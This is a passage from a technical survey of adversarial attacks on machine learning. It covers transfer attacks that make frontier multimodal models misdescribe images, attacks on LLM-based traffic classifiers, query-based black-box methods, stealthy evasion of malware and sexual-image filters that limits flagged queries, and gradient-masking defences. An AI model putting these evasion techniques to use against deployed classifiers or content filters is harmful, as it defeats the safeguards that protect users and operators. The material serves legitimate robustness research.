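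Nie and colleagues altered 1,000 pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and sent them to ten models they class as frontier and commercial, although four have published weights. FOA-Attack, one of the competing attacks in the table, also matches the features of individual patches in the two pictures. M-Attack-V2 stabilizes the original M-Attack by using several crops per step, and MPCAttack adds surrogates trained in other ways.

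| Target | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 43.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 76.4% | 76.7% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.3% | 66.7% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 50.1% | 79.6% | 66.3% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 40.9% | 41.4% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 52.2% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 79.7% |
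| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 37.6% | 51.4% | 45.5% | 64.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 58.1% | 83.0% | 81.6% | 84.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 31.1% | 40.6% | 59.8% | 53.6% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 17.0% | 26.5% | 46.3% | 47.2% | 70.6% |
| **Average** | **36.2%** | **44.0%** | **65.5%** | **64.6%** | **77.1%** |

(The paper's list of exact versions gives Grok 4.1 Fast instead of Grok 4.3.)

M-Attack, FOA-Attack and O-Attack used the same three CLIP models as surrogates, so the rise from 36.2% for M-Attack and 44.0% for FOA-Attack to 77.1% for O-Attack comes from the method rather than better surrogates. M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack used additional surrogates but still did worse than O-Attack on average. O-Attack's lead over them is large on GPT-5.4 and Step 3.7 Flash, but only 1.7 points on GLM-4.6V.

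### What counts as success

A language model judges whether each attack has worked. The attacked model first captions the altered picture and the target picture separately. The judge then rates how similar the two captions are, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counts as a success. Its instructions are to ignore fine detail and to give 0.5 to 0.7 when the captions share the same subject but differ in perspective or have missing details.

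A success therefore means that the target's description roughly matched the scene the attacker chose. In one example, most models described sheep when given a picture of a motorboat, but many placed the sheep in a truck or another vehicle, and some mentioned the Yamaha name visible on the boat. In another, Seed 2.0 Lite described the canal boats the attacker wanted but called the picture distorted and glitched. The success rate falls as the cutoff rises and approaches zero for many models at the strictest settings.

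However, the judge is unlikely to have counted many failed attacks as successes, since two older attacks with the same budget had average success rates of only 2.1% and 0.6% on the ten models.

In a separate test that did not depend on captions, O-Attack cut the average accuracy of six of the models on questions about pictures from 60.7% to 16.1%. This shows that the models' answers no longer reflected the original picture, but not that they reflected the one the attacker chose.

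Pictures meant to make models answer harmful requests have transferred poorly, as Gupta and colleagues discuss. O-Attack instead aims to change what the model recognizes in the picture, which probably depends more on features that many image encoders share.

### Smaller budgets, fewer surrogates and more reasoning

Nie and colleagues varied the attack on six of the ten models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The size of the budget mattered a great deal.

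| Budget | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 12.2% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 29.7% | 34.3% | 60.2% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 39.7% | 46.2% | 69.7% | 81.4% |

At the smallest perturbation budget, O-Attack's success rate ranged from 25% on Kimi K2.5 to 59% on Qwen3.5. At a budget of 12/255, MPCAttack did slightly better than O-Attack on Gemini and Qwen.

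More surrogates helped O-Attack, but with diminishing returns. At the full budget, it averaged 60.0% with one CLIP model, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four. Even with one surrogate, it beat FOA-Attack with three. Removing dropout lowered O-Attack's average from 81.4% to 71.2%, and removing the captions lowered it to 64.2%. These tests suggest that the attacker's method matters at least as much as the number of surrogates.

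The attack also takes little compute. With ten crops per step, one picture took about 245 seconds on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. With three crops, it took about 86 seconds, and the average success rate was 71.7%.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce the attack's success when Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning, from none to extra high. On GPT-5.5, success rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at the high setting. If the test used about 100 pictures, as the whole-number percentages suggest, this gap could be chance, so it is only weak evidence that reasoning makes models more vulnerable. Reasoning probably failed to reveal the pictures' inconsistencies because it started from the same misleading features.

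### Have newer models become harder to fool?

M-Attack's success rate was more than 90% on OpenAI's models in 2025 and 29.1% on GPT-5.4 in 2026. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so the drop may not reflect a large gain in resistance. Li and colleagues, who reported the 2025 figure, used a keyword-matching score alongside a language-model judge. Nie and colleagues, who reported the 2026 figure, also used a judge, but they cite two other papers for their cutoff of 0.5, so the 2025 cutoff may have been different.

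Some of the drop is probably because newer models resist M-Attack better. In Nie and colleagues' tests, M-Attack succeeded 73.9% of the time on LLaVA v1.6, an older open model, well above its rate on any of the ten frontier models. O-Attack used the same three surrogates and overcame much of whatever resistance the newer models had gained.

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, appear only in side tests. The Claude and Gemini models in the main test were not their makers' largest, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. Nie and colleagues warn against assuming that a result for one version applies to others in the same family.

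### Network traffic

Transfer also matters outside images. Intrusion detectors sort network connections into normal traffic and various kinds of attack, and researchers have begun to use language models for this by describing each connection in text. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, tested seven open language models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters and compared them with a small neural network and LightGBM, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

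The attacker trained a surrogate, XGBoost, which also combines decision trees, on the same data as the conventional detectors and never queried the targets. The attacker could alter only features that the sender of the traffic controls, such as the number of bytes sent, but not the number in the reply. This left 14 to 27 features, depending on the dataset. The table shows how often a version of PGD changed a correct answer, averaged over budgets from 1% to 50% of each feature's range.

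| Dataset | Language models (average) | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% |

The language models were far easier to fool than LightGBM on RT-IoT2022, moderately easier on CIC-IDS-2018, and harder on HIKARI-2021. The attacks rarely fooled the neural network, but that may only be because attacks made on tree-based models transfer poorly to it.

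Li also tried a greedy attack that repeatedly changes whichever single feature raises the surrogate's loss most. It transferred worse than PGD to every language model, with an average success rate of 0.5% on RT-IoT2022. It was more successful than PGD in one case, against a LightGBM model that agreed with the surrogate on 98% of inputs. This is consistent with image attacks, where a change fitted closely to one surrogate works mainly on very similar models.

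Transfer may explain less of the high rates for language models than it seems to. Decision trees have no useful gradients, so Li estimated the slope for each feature by raising that feature by a thousandth of its range. A tree's output is flat between thresholds, so many of these estimates were probably zero. Features with a zero estimate would have stayed at their random starting values.

Li's own control supports this suspicion. On RT-IoT2022, the attack changed 60.7% of one language model's answers, while random changes of the same size altered 45.2%. On HIKARI-2021, the figures were 12.6% and 8.9%. When the prompts gave the same features in JSON, a common data format, random changes did as well as the attack or better.

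Some of the altered connections could not exist because they contained fractions of a packet. On NSL-KDD, rounding these values cut the success rate by 22% to 26% at the larger budgets. Li also did not turn the altered features back into real traffic or check that the attacks would still work. The study therefore supports the claim that these language models are fragile better than the claim that an attacker can use a surrogate to work out how to change the input.

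## Is a surrogate worth building when the target can be queried directly?

A surrogate's gradients may not resemble the target's. An attacker who can query the target can measure its gradients directly, which removes the doubt about transfer but takes many queries for each input.

### Measuring slopes from scores

The toy classifier gave up its gradient when the attacker raised each feature slightly and watched the score. In *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) the attacker does the same to deep networks, but moves each feature both up and down:

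slope of feature i ≈ (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

Here f is the attacker's loss, computed from the target's scores, eᵢ is a change to feature i alone, and h is a small step. Stepping in both directions cancels most of the error from curvature. For the function x² at x = 1, a one-sided step of 0.1 gives a slope of 2.1, while the two-sided formula gives the correct value, 2.

A 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,528 colour values, so estimating one full gradient at two queries per value takes 301,056 queries, and an attack like PGD needs a new gradient at every step. ZOO instead picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, adjusts those values and repeats. On large pictures, it can also search for a coarse change of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarge it to full size. For Inception v3, this leaves 3,072 values to choose from instead of 268,203.

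ZOO minimizes a version of Carlini and Wagner's loss, so it is natural to compare it with their white-box attack. The table shows the success rates of both on small images, along with those of two attacks that used a surrogate.

| Attack | MNIST: untargeted / targeted | CIFAR-10: untargeted / targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, white-box | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| ZOO | 100% / 98.9% | 100% / 96.8% |
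| FGSM on a surrogate | 40.6% / 7.5% | 76.1% / 11.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner on a surrogate | 33.3% / 26.7% | 25.3% / 5.3% |

ZOO's changes were also almost as small as the white-box attack's. But the comparison with the surrogate was uneven. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained the surrogate by the method of Papernot and colleagues, with 150 seeds and five rounds of augmentation. By that method's formula, this takes 4,800 queries in total, and the attacker uses only the labels. ZOO used scores, and a single run on one MNIST digit could take 768,000 queries.

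In an untargeted test on Inception v3, ZOO fooled the network on 88.9% of images, using up to 384,000 queries per image. In a targeted attack, ZOO needed about 3.9 million queries before the network first classified a bagel as a grand piano.

### Random directions

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number of queries by changing all the features at once, using a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker adds a faint random pattern to the original picture to make one version and subtracts the same pattern from the original to make another. The difference between the two versions' scores gives the slope along that pattern. The attacker then multiplies each pattern by its slope and averages the results.

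Take four patterns for the toy classifier: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, −1). The score's slopes along them are 1.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Multiplying each pattern by its slope and averaging gives (2, −1, 0.5), which is exactly the gradient. (NES draws its patterns from Gaussian noise, so it only approaches the gradient as the number of patterns grows.)

Eight queries is a lot for three features, but an attacker can succeed with far fewer queries than an accurate estimate would need. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used 50 queries per step, however many pixels the picture had. With 25 patterns and 268,203 colour values, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(25/268,203), or 0.01. The attack still works because the errors point in different directions at each step and largely cancel out, while the small correct part accumulates.

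In tests on Inception v3, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and a random target class for each picture, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time and took a median of 11,550 queries. A second version was tested for an attacker who sees only the top label and its score. This attacker can't start from the original picture, because the target class isn't the top label and its score is hidden. The attack instead starts from a photograph of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original, keeping the target class as the top label. This version succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries.

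When the model returns only labels, the attacker has to construct a score from them. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues did this by adding random noise to the current image 50 times and measuring how often the model still returned the target label. Their attack took a median of 2.7 million queries and succeeded 90% of the time.

They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only a few labels. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, they made it label a picture of skiers "dog". This is only one picture, but Google had trained the service on its own data, whereas Papernot and colleagues had supplied the training data for the Google model they attacked.

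### Random search

The attacker doesn't need a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, simply try random changes and keep the ones that help:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering every colour by the full budget ε.
2. Choose a square at random, and for each colour choose at random whether to raise or lower it by ε throughout the square.
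3. Query the target with the new picture. Keep the square if the loss improves, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with smaller squares as the search goes on.

For a 224-by-224 picture, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and shrink to about 3 if the attack uses all 10,000 queries. Squares suit convolutional networks because the first layer scans the picture with small square filters, and among patches with the same number of pixels, a square fully covers the most filter positions. In a test on ResNet-50, the attack needed 401 queries on average when it updated scattered pixels with independent signs, and 73 when it updated squares with a uniform change to each colour.

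With a perturbation budget of 0.05, the untargeted attack took an average of 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16 when it succeeded. It failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and on none for the other two. The median for VGG-16 was a single query, so the stripes alone were usually enough.

Random search can do almost as well as white-box attacks when many queries are allowed. On the hardened MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the Square Attack cut accuracy to 88.25%, while the best white-box attack at the time cut it to 88.13%. The Square Attack used 50 runs per image with up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image.

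### Following the boundary with labels alone

Labels give information about slopes only near the decision boundary. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), therefore starts with a picture that the target already misclassifies, such as random noise, or with a picture of the target class if the attack is targeted. It then takes a small random step that keeps the same distance from the original picture, followed by a smaller step towards the original. If the target still gives a wrong answer, the attack keeps the move, and otherwise it tries another. The picture gradually becomes more like the original while the label stays wrong.

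The attack adjusts its step sizes. When the sideways steps are short enough that the boundary is nearly flat over their length, about half of them should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the attack shortens its sideways steps.

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack found smaller changes than Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, but it took an average of 1.2 million queries to converge, while the white-box attack ran the network 16,000 times and computed 16,000 gradients. Brendel and colleagues note that the altered pictures look almost unchanged long before the search converges. They also attacked two Clarifai models that recognized brands and celebrities. Most of these changes had to be much larger than on the ImageNet networks, and some left slightly visible noise.

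Much of the Boundary Attack's effort goes into moves that it throws away. HopSkipJump, introduced by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, learns from those failures too. Each round has three parts:

1. **Find the boundary.** Halve the interval between the misclassified picture and the original repeatedly, until the misclassified picture lies just past the boundary.
2. **Estimate the gradient.** Make at least 100 tiny random moves from that point. Add up the moves that keep the answer wrong and subtract those that make it right.
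3. **Jump.** Take a long step in the resulting direction, and halve it until the answer stays wrong.

Suppose the attacker tries the four patterns from the NES example at the toy classifier's boundary. The score rises along all four, so every move produces the same label. Averaging the patterns gives (1, 0, 0), which identifies the most important feature but misses the other two, because a label shows only which way the score moved, not how far. More patterns would recover some of the missing information.

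On ResNet-50, after 1,000 queries per picture, the median largest pixel change was 0.057 for HopSkipJump and 0.262 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the medians fell to 0.007 and 0.030. Targeted attacks were much harder. HopSkipJump's median was still 0.091, or 23 brightness levels, after 20,000 queries.

Later methods save queries by measuring less precisely. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by trying both at the same distance from the original. If only one fools the target, it is the better direction, so the attacker doesn't need to find exactly where either crosses the boundary.

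### How the methods compare

The next table includes Liu and colleagues' test of targeted attacks, which used four ready-made networks as surrogates for a fifth. All the targets are ImageNet classifiers, but the tests used different images and measured perturbation size differently.

| Attack | Answers used | Target and goal | Queries per picture | Size of change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
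| Four surrogates (2016) | None | ResNet-50, targeted | 0 | About 30 of 255 levels (root-mean-square) | 46% |
| ZOO (2017) | Scores | Inception v3, untargeted | Up to 384,000 | Average L2 of 1.20 | 88.9% |
| NES (2018) | Scores | Inception v3, targeted | Median 11,550 | L-infinity up to 0.05 | 99.2% |
| NES (2018) | Labels | Inception v3, targeted | Median 2.7 million | L-infinity up to 0.05 | 90% |
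| Square Attack (2019) | Scores | Inception v3, untargeted | Average 197 | L-infinity up to 0.05 | 99.7% |
| HopSkipJump (2019) | Labels | ResNet-50, untargeted | 1,000 | L-infinity up to 0.057 | 50% |
| HopSkipJump (2019) | Labels | ResNet-50, untargeted | 20,000 | L-infinity up to 0.007 | 50% |

(The success rate for HopSkipJump is 50% because the sizes are medians. It always ends with a misclassified picture, though the change may be large.)

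An untargeted attack on a model that returns scores nearly always succeeds within a few hundred queries, so building a surrogate is hard to justify. If the model returns only labels, or the attacker wants a specific target class, the attack may need thousands of queries per image, and a surrogate could save many of them. Among query attacks, Suya and colleagues find that estimating gradients works better for making the change to the image as small as possible, while gradient-free search tends to do better when the number of queries is fixed.

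### Using a surrogate and queries together

Attackers can also combine the two approaches. In the simplest hybrid, the attacker makes an adversarial example on a surrogate and sends it to the target. If it works, the attack ends after one query. If it fails, the attacker uses it as the starting point for a query attack. If transfer succeeds 40% of the time and the query attack would take 11,550 queries on any picture, the hybrid averages about 6,900 queries, even if the starting point doesn't shorten the query attack. The real saving could be smaller, because the pictures on which transfer fails may also be the hardest for the query attack.

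A surrogate's gradient can also guide the search after that. If its cosine with the target's gradient is 0.2, NES would need about 11,000 random patterns, or 22,000 queries, at every step to estimate the target's gradient equally well on an image of Inception v3's input size. With the surrogate, the attacker needs only two queries to measure the target's slope along the surrogate's gradient. If the slope is close to zero, the surrogate is misleading at that point and the attacker can go back to random patterns.

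The errors in NES estimates are random, so more queries remove them. A surrogate's errors come from what it has learned, so repeating the calculation doesn't help, and the attacker has to check against the target. *GreedyPixel* makes this check for sparse changes. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright say that the Biased Boundary Attack, which mixes a surrogate's gradient into the random steps of the Boundary Attack, needs far fewer queries than the original if the surrogate's gradients suit the target.

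Other hybrids use the queries to improve the surrogate, for example by training it further on the target's outputs or by adjusting the weights in a group of surrogates. In one such method, Chistyakova and Pautov retrain a surrogate for each image. They report that the method beat existing black-box attacks on ImageNet.

The hybrid attacks with ready-made surrogates that Suya and colleagues review assume that the target returns scores for every class and that the surrogates were trained on similar data. Those studies therefore report reductions in queries under favourable conditions. An attacker who sees only labels has more to gain from a surrogate, but may not have one as good.

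### When does a surrogate pay for itself?

An attacker can use one surrogate for any number of inputs, while a query attack starts again with each one. In the ZOO experiments on MNIST, the surrogate took 6.16 minutes to train, after which FGSM altered each digit in 0.002 seconds. ZOO took 1.38 minutes per digit, so the surrogate was faster overall for five or more digits. However, FGSM on the surrogate fooled the target only 40.6% of the time, while ZOO succeeded every time.

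Training a surrogate with 6,400 queries takes about as many queries as running HopSkipJump on six images at 1,000 queries each, or the Square Attack on 32 images at 197 each. These figures come from different tasks, so the break-even points are only rough. An attacker with ready-made surrogates, such as the three CLIP models used in O-Attack, needs no training queries.

Whether the lower success rate matters depends on the attacker. A spammer who sends a million messages can profit if 40% get through. Someone who needs one particular file to pass a scanner can't settle for a 40% chance and would do better to add queries, if the scanner allows them.

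ZOO and the Square Attack rely on class scores, which O-Attack's targets don't return. To use either method on them, an attacker would first have to turn each answer into a number, perhaps by measuring how closely a caption matches the intended one.

### Counting the cost

Queries take time and money. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues report that Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018, after the first 2,500, which were free. At $2.40 per 1,000, ignoring the free queries, the median NES attack would cost about $28 if the service returned scores and $6,480 if it returned only labels. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, 11,550 queries take about six and a half minutes and 1.2 million take 11 hours. A service may also detect a long series of nearly identical pictures.

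But some queries are riskier than others. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, consider filters that look for malware or banned pictures. An upload that passes costs the attacker almost nothing, whereas one that the filter flags may lead to a suspended account. They propose this measure:

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, and c₀ is the base cost of each. Q_flagged is the number of queries the filter flags, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flagged query.

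The standard attacks do badly by this measure. The next table shows the median number of queries needed to reduce the median largest pixel change to 8/255 on ResNet-50, or the median L2 change to 10. Each answer that returns the original class counts as a flag. RayS, another label-only attack, searches by flipping the direction of the change in rectangular blocks.

| Attack | Measure | Total queries | Flagged |
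|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | L-infinity | 328 | 244 |

Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the flags by changing how an attack finds the boundary. Suppose one picture passes the filter, another gets flagged, and the attacker wants to find the boundary between them to within a thousandth of the distance. Repeated halving takes about 10 queries, and the filter flags about half of them. If the attacker starts at the unflagged picture and moves a thousandth of the way with each query, the search may take 1,000 queries but ends at the first flag. Searching in coarse steps and then in fine ones takes at most about 63 queries and two flags.

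The stealthy version of RayS made about half as many flagged queries as the original, but two to three times as many queries in total. The tradeoff was much worse for HopSkipJump with an L2 measure, where flagged queries fell by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 while unflagged queries rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400. That makes sense only if a flag is about a thousand times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary query. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that these stealthy attacks give ordinary queries no weight, and can make millions of them for every hundred flags. It designs attacks for cases where a flag is worse than an ordinary query, but not infinitely worse.

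Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a commercial detector of sexual images on 200 pictures. Their version of RayS needed 79 flagged queries to reduce the largest change to any pixel value to a median of 32/255, while the original needed 172. Changes that large are noticeable. The detector was much harder to fool than the laboratory models, probably in part because real services take 8-bit pictures. Label-only attacks often compare distances smaller than one brightness level, which these pictures can't store.

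The case for ready-made surrogates is much stronger when the attacker has to limit flags. If transferred examples work 40% of the time and the attacker tries each picture once, each success comes with an average of 1.5 failures, and so 1.5 flags. In the laboratory tests, the stealthy version of RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries per picture to reach a median change of 8/255. An attacker who trains a surrogate on the filter's answers loses some of this advantage, because the training set has to include inputs that the filter flags.

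### Comparisons on unequal terms

Published comparisons often omit some of the resources an attack uses or give one attack more information than the other. Suya and colleagues found papers that claimed to beat an earlier attack but had given their own attack information the earlier one lacked. In one case, the claim no longer held once Suya and colleagues let the earlier attack use surrogates too. The comparison between ZOO and its surrogate was similarly unequal.

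The bias can also favour surrogates. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that studies of hybrids count the queries saved but not the computation needed to train the surrogates, which is considerable for ImageNet. Suya and colleagues note that studies of transfer usually give every attack the same number of steps on the surrogate. But a step can take much longer in one attack than in another, and an attacker cares about the total time. Some attacks succeed much more often when the limit is on time instead.

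### What do real attackers do?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry argued that attackers use simpler methods than computing gradients. In one case study, they looked at phishing pages that had given a commercial detector trouble and found that the attackers had used tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the team could not identify any attacker who had used gradients to craft a real attack.

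*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about intrusion detectors. Outsiders don't have a deployed detector's gradients and usually can't query it. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. The paper cites Apruzzese and others for the view that simple changes made without a model or queries are the most practical attack.

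This evidence has an important limit because a victim sees the altered file or message but not the calculation behind it. A successful gradient attack might also go unnoticed. An attacker who doesn't compute gradients may still be using queries. The Square Attack needs no gradient, and someone who keeps rewording a message until it gets through is doing a crude random search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best.

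MITRE's catalogue includes a clear example of a surrogate attack on a deployed product. In 2019, security researchers noticed that Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into message headers. They collected the scores, trained a copy of the filter on them, and used the copy to work out how to write emails that the real filter would score favourably. The filter could have done its job by revealing only its decision on each email.

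That was a demonstration by researchers, not a crime. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from the same catalogue, and found this limitation to be common. Researchers had carried out some of the attacks without malice, even against live systems, and it was unclear who else would want to. Other attacks would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

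Real services also behave differently from laboratory models. In a large study published in 2022, Yuhao Mao and others tested transfer attacks on major commercial vision services. Simpler surrogates did not reliably work better, contrary to what Demontis and colleagues had found with small models, and no single network design was always the best surrogate. An attacker therefore can't rely on laboratory results to choose a surrogate for a commercial service, and may need a few queries to find one that works.

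## Does hiding the gradients or the model protect it?

Defenders who can't remove a model's adversarial examples can try to make them harder to find. Gradient masking does this by making the model's gradients useless to an attacker while leaving the adversarial examples in place. Some defenders mask gradients on purpose, while others do it by accident and mistake the result for real resistance.

### A flat output and an unmoved boundary

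Suppose the toy classifier turns its score, s = 2a − b + 0.5c, into a probability of "yes":

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

For the input (0.4, 0.5, 0.2), the score is 0.4 and the probability is about 0.60. The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) × (2, −1, 0.5), or about (0.48, −0.24, 0.12). An attacker who wants a "no" would therefore lower a, raise b and lower c.

Suppose the defender multiplies the score by 100 before applying the formula. The probability for the same input is then within 10⁻¹⁷ of 1, and a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds it to exactly 1. The factor 1 − p becomes 0, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0). The sign of 0 is 0, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged. The computed gradient is zero wherever the original score is above about 0.17, which covers most "yes" inputs that aren't close to the boundary.

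The boundary hasn't moved, because 100s is positive exactly when s is. Lowering a by 0.25 therefore still produces a "no".

An attacker who has the parameters can undo the defence by dividing the score by 100. An attacker without them can train a smooth surrogate on the target's answers, which the defence didn't change. If the surrogate learns the weights 1, −1 and 1, which have the right signs but the wrong sizes, FGSM on the surrogate with an ε of 0.115 lowers the target's original score from 0.4 to −0.0025 and changes the answer to "no". *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) gives the same explanation for deep networks, that the defence flattens the target's outputs but not the surrogate's.

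Some classifiers mask their gradients by design. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training example, so its output is constant except where the label changes. Papernot and colleagues point out that adversarial examples made on a smoothed version of such a classifier had already fooled the original. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) discusses gradient masking under the old computer-security principle that a protection mechanism's design should not be secret.

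### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that affects a deep network in much the same way as the factor of 100. It uses a softmax with an extra setting, the temperature T, which divides every logit z:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

The defender then follows four steps:

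1. Train a network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities that the teacher gives for each training picture.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 when using the second network.

During training, the second network learns logits large enough to give confident answers even after division by 100. Step 4 removes the division, so the logits are about 100 times too large. Carlini and Wagner found that their total size averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. The probabilities of the wrong classes usually round to 0, and so do the gradients.

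On one network, defensive distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%, and it made the gradients smaller by a factor of 10³⁰. But Papernot and colleagues, a team that included four of the defence's developers, later defeated it with a surrogate. They distilled digit classifiers at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on these networks, but it succeeded at every temperature when they ran it on a surrogate trained on the labels those networks assigned.

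A surrogate isn't necessary. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the inputs to the softmax and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack then made the distilled model predict the chosen class for 96.4% of pictures, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their three later attacks, one each for L0, L2 and L-infinity budgets, succeeded every time. For a random target class on MNIST, distillation raised the average number of pixels they had to change only from 16 to 19, and the average L2 change from 1.76 to 2.2.

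However, FGSM still failed when Carlini and Wagner undid the scaling by dividing the logits by T, and they could not explain why. A defender who tested only FGSM, even with this correction, would have thought the network was safe. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

### Adversarial training can mask gradients too

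Adversarial training, or hardening, trains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. In the form that Mądry and colleagues used, the defender looks for the weights θ that minimize

average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where the maximum is over all changes δ within the budget. No one can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with an attack such as FGSM or PGD.

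Training against a weak attack can lower the loss in two ways. The model may learn to classify the altered pictures correctly, or its gradients may change so that the attack no longer finds pictures the model misclassifies. The second is called gradient masking.

Papernot and colleagues hardened digit classifiers with FGSM. They then attacked each classifier with FGSM directly, and afterward with FGSM examples made on a surrogate model.

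| ε in training | ε in the attack | Success of direct attack | Success of attack from surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

When the classifier was trained at an ε of 0.15 and attacked at an ε of 0.3, the surrogate attack succeeded almost four times as often as the direct attack. The classifier therefore had many adversarial examples that the direct attack did not find using the classifier's own gradients. When the classifier was trained at an ε of 0.3, both attacks nearly always failed at that ε.

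Papernot and colleagues concluded that resistance to tiny changes is a form of masking, but that resistance to larger changes does stop the black-box attack. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker because both attacks used FGSM, and networks hardened with FGSM can still have no resistance to PGD.

The researchers also tried to harden a model on Google's service. The service could not make new adversarial examples during training, so they added a large batch only occasionally. The resulting model misclassified 8.75% of unaltered digits and, after six rounds of surrogate training, every adversarial digit.

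### When a black-box attack beats a white-box attack

If a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack in a test, the white-box attack was not the best one available, because the attacker could have used the black-box attack instead. The model is therefore weaker than the white-box result suggests. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list this as one of five signs of masking. The others are:

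- a single gradient step works better than repeated steps;
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found the black-box sign in a version of Inception v3 hardened on ImageNet with a one-step attack. The network made errors on 26.6% of pictures when they ran that attack on it directly, but on 40.8% under the strongest attack transferred from other networks. (These rates include ordinary mistakes, which the network made on 22% of unaltered pictures.)

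The hardened network's average gradient was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary Inception v3, so its output wasn't flat. But the gradient changed sharply close to each picture and so pointed in directions that didn't help an attacker. Examples made on the hardened network were also weaker against other models. They caused errors on 31.1% of pictures in Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples made on the ordinary Inception v3.

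To get around the misleading gradients, Tramèr and colleagues took a random step of half the budget before computing the gradient. This raised the hardened network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that took two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a first step along the gradient at the original picture was less effective than a random one.

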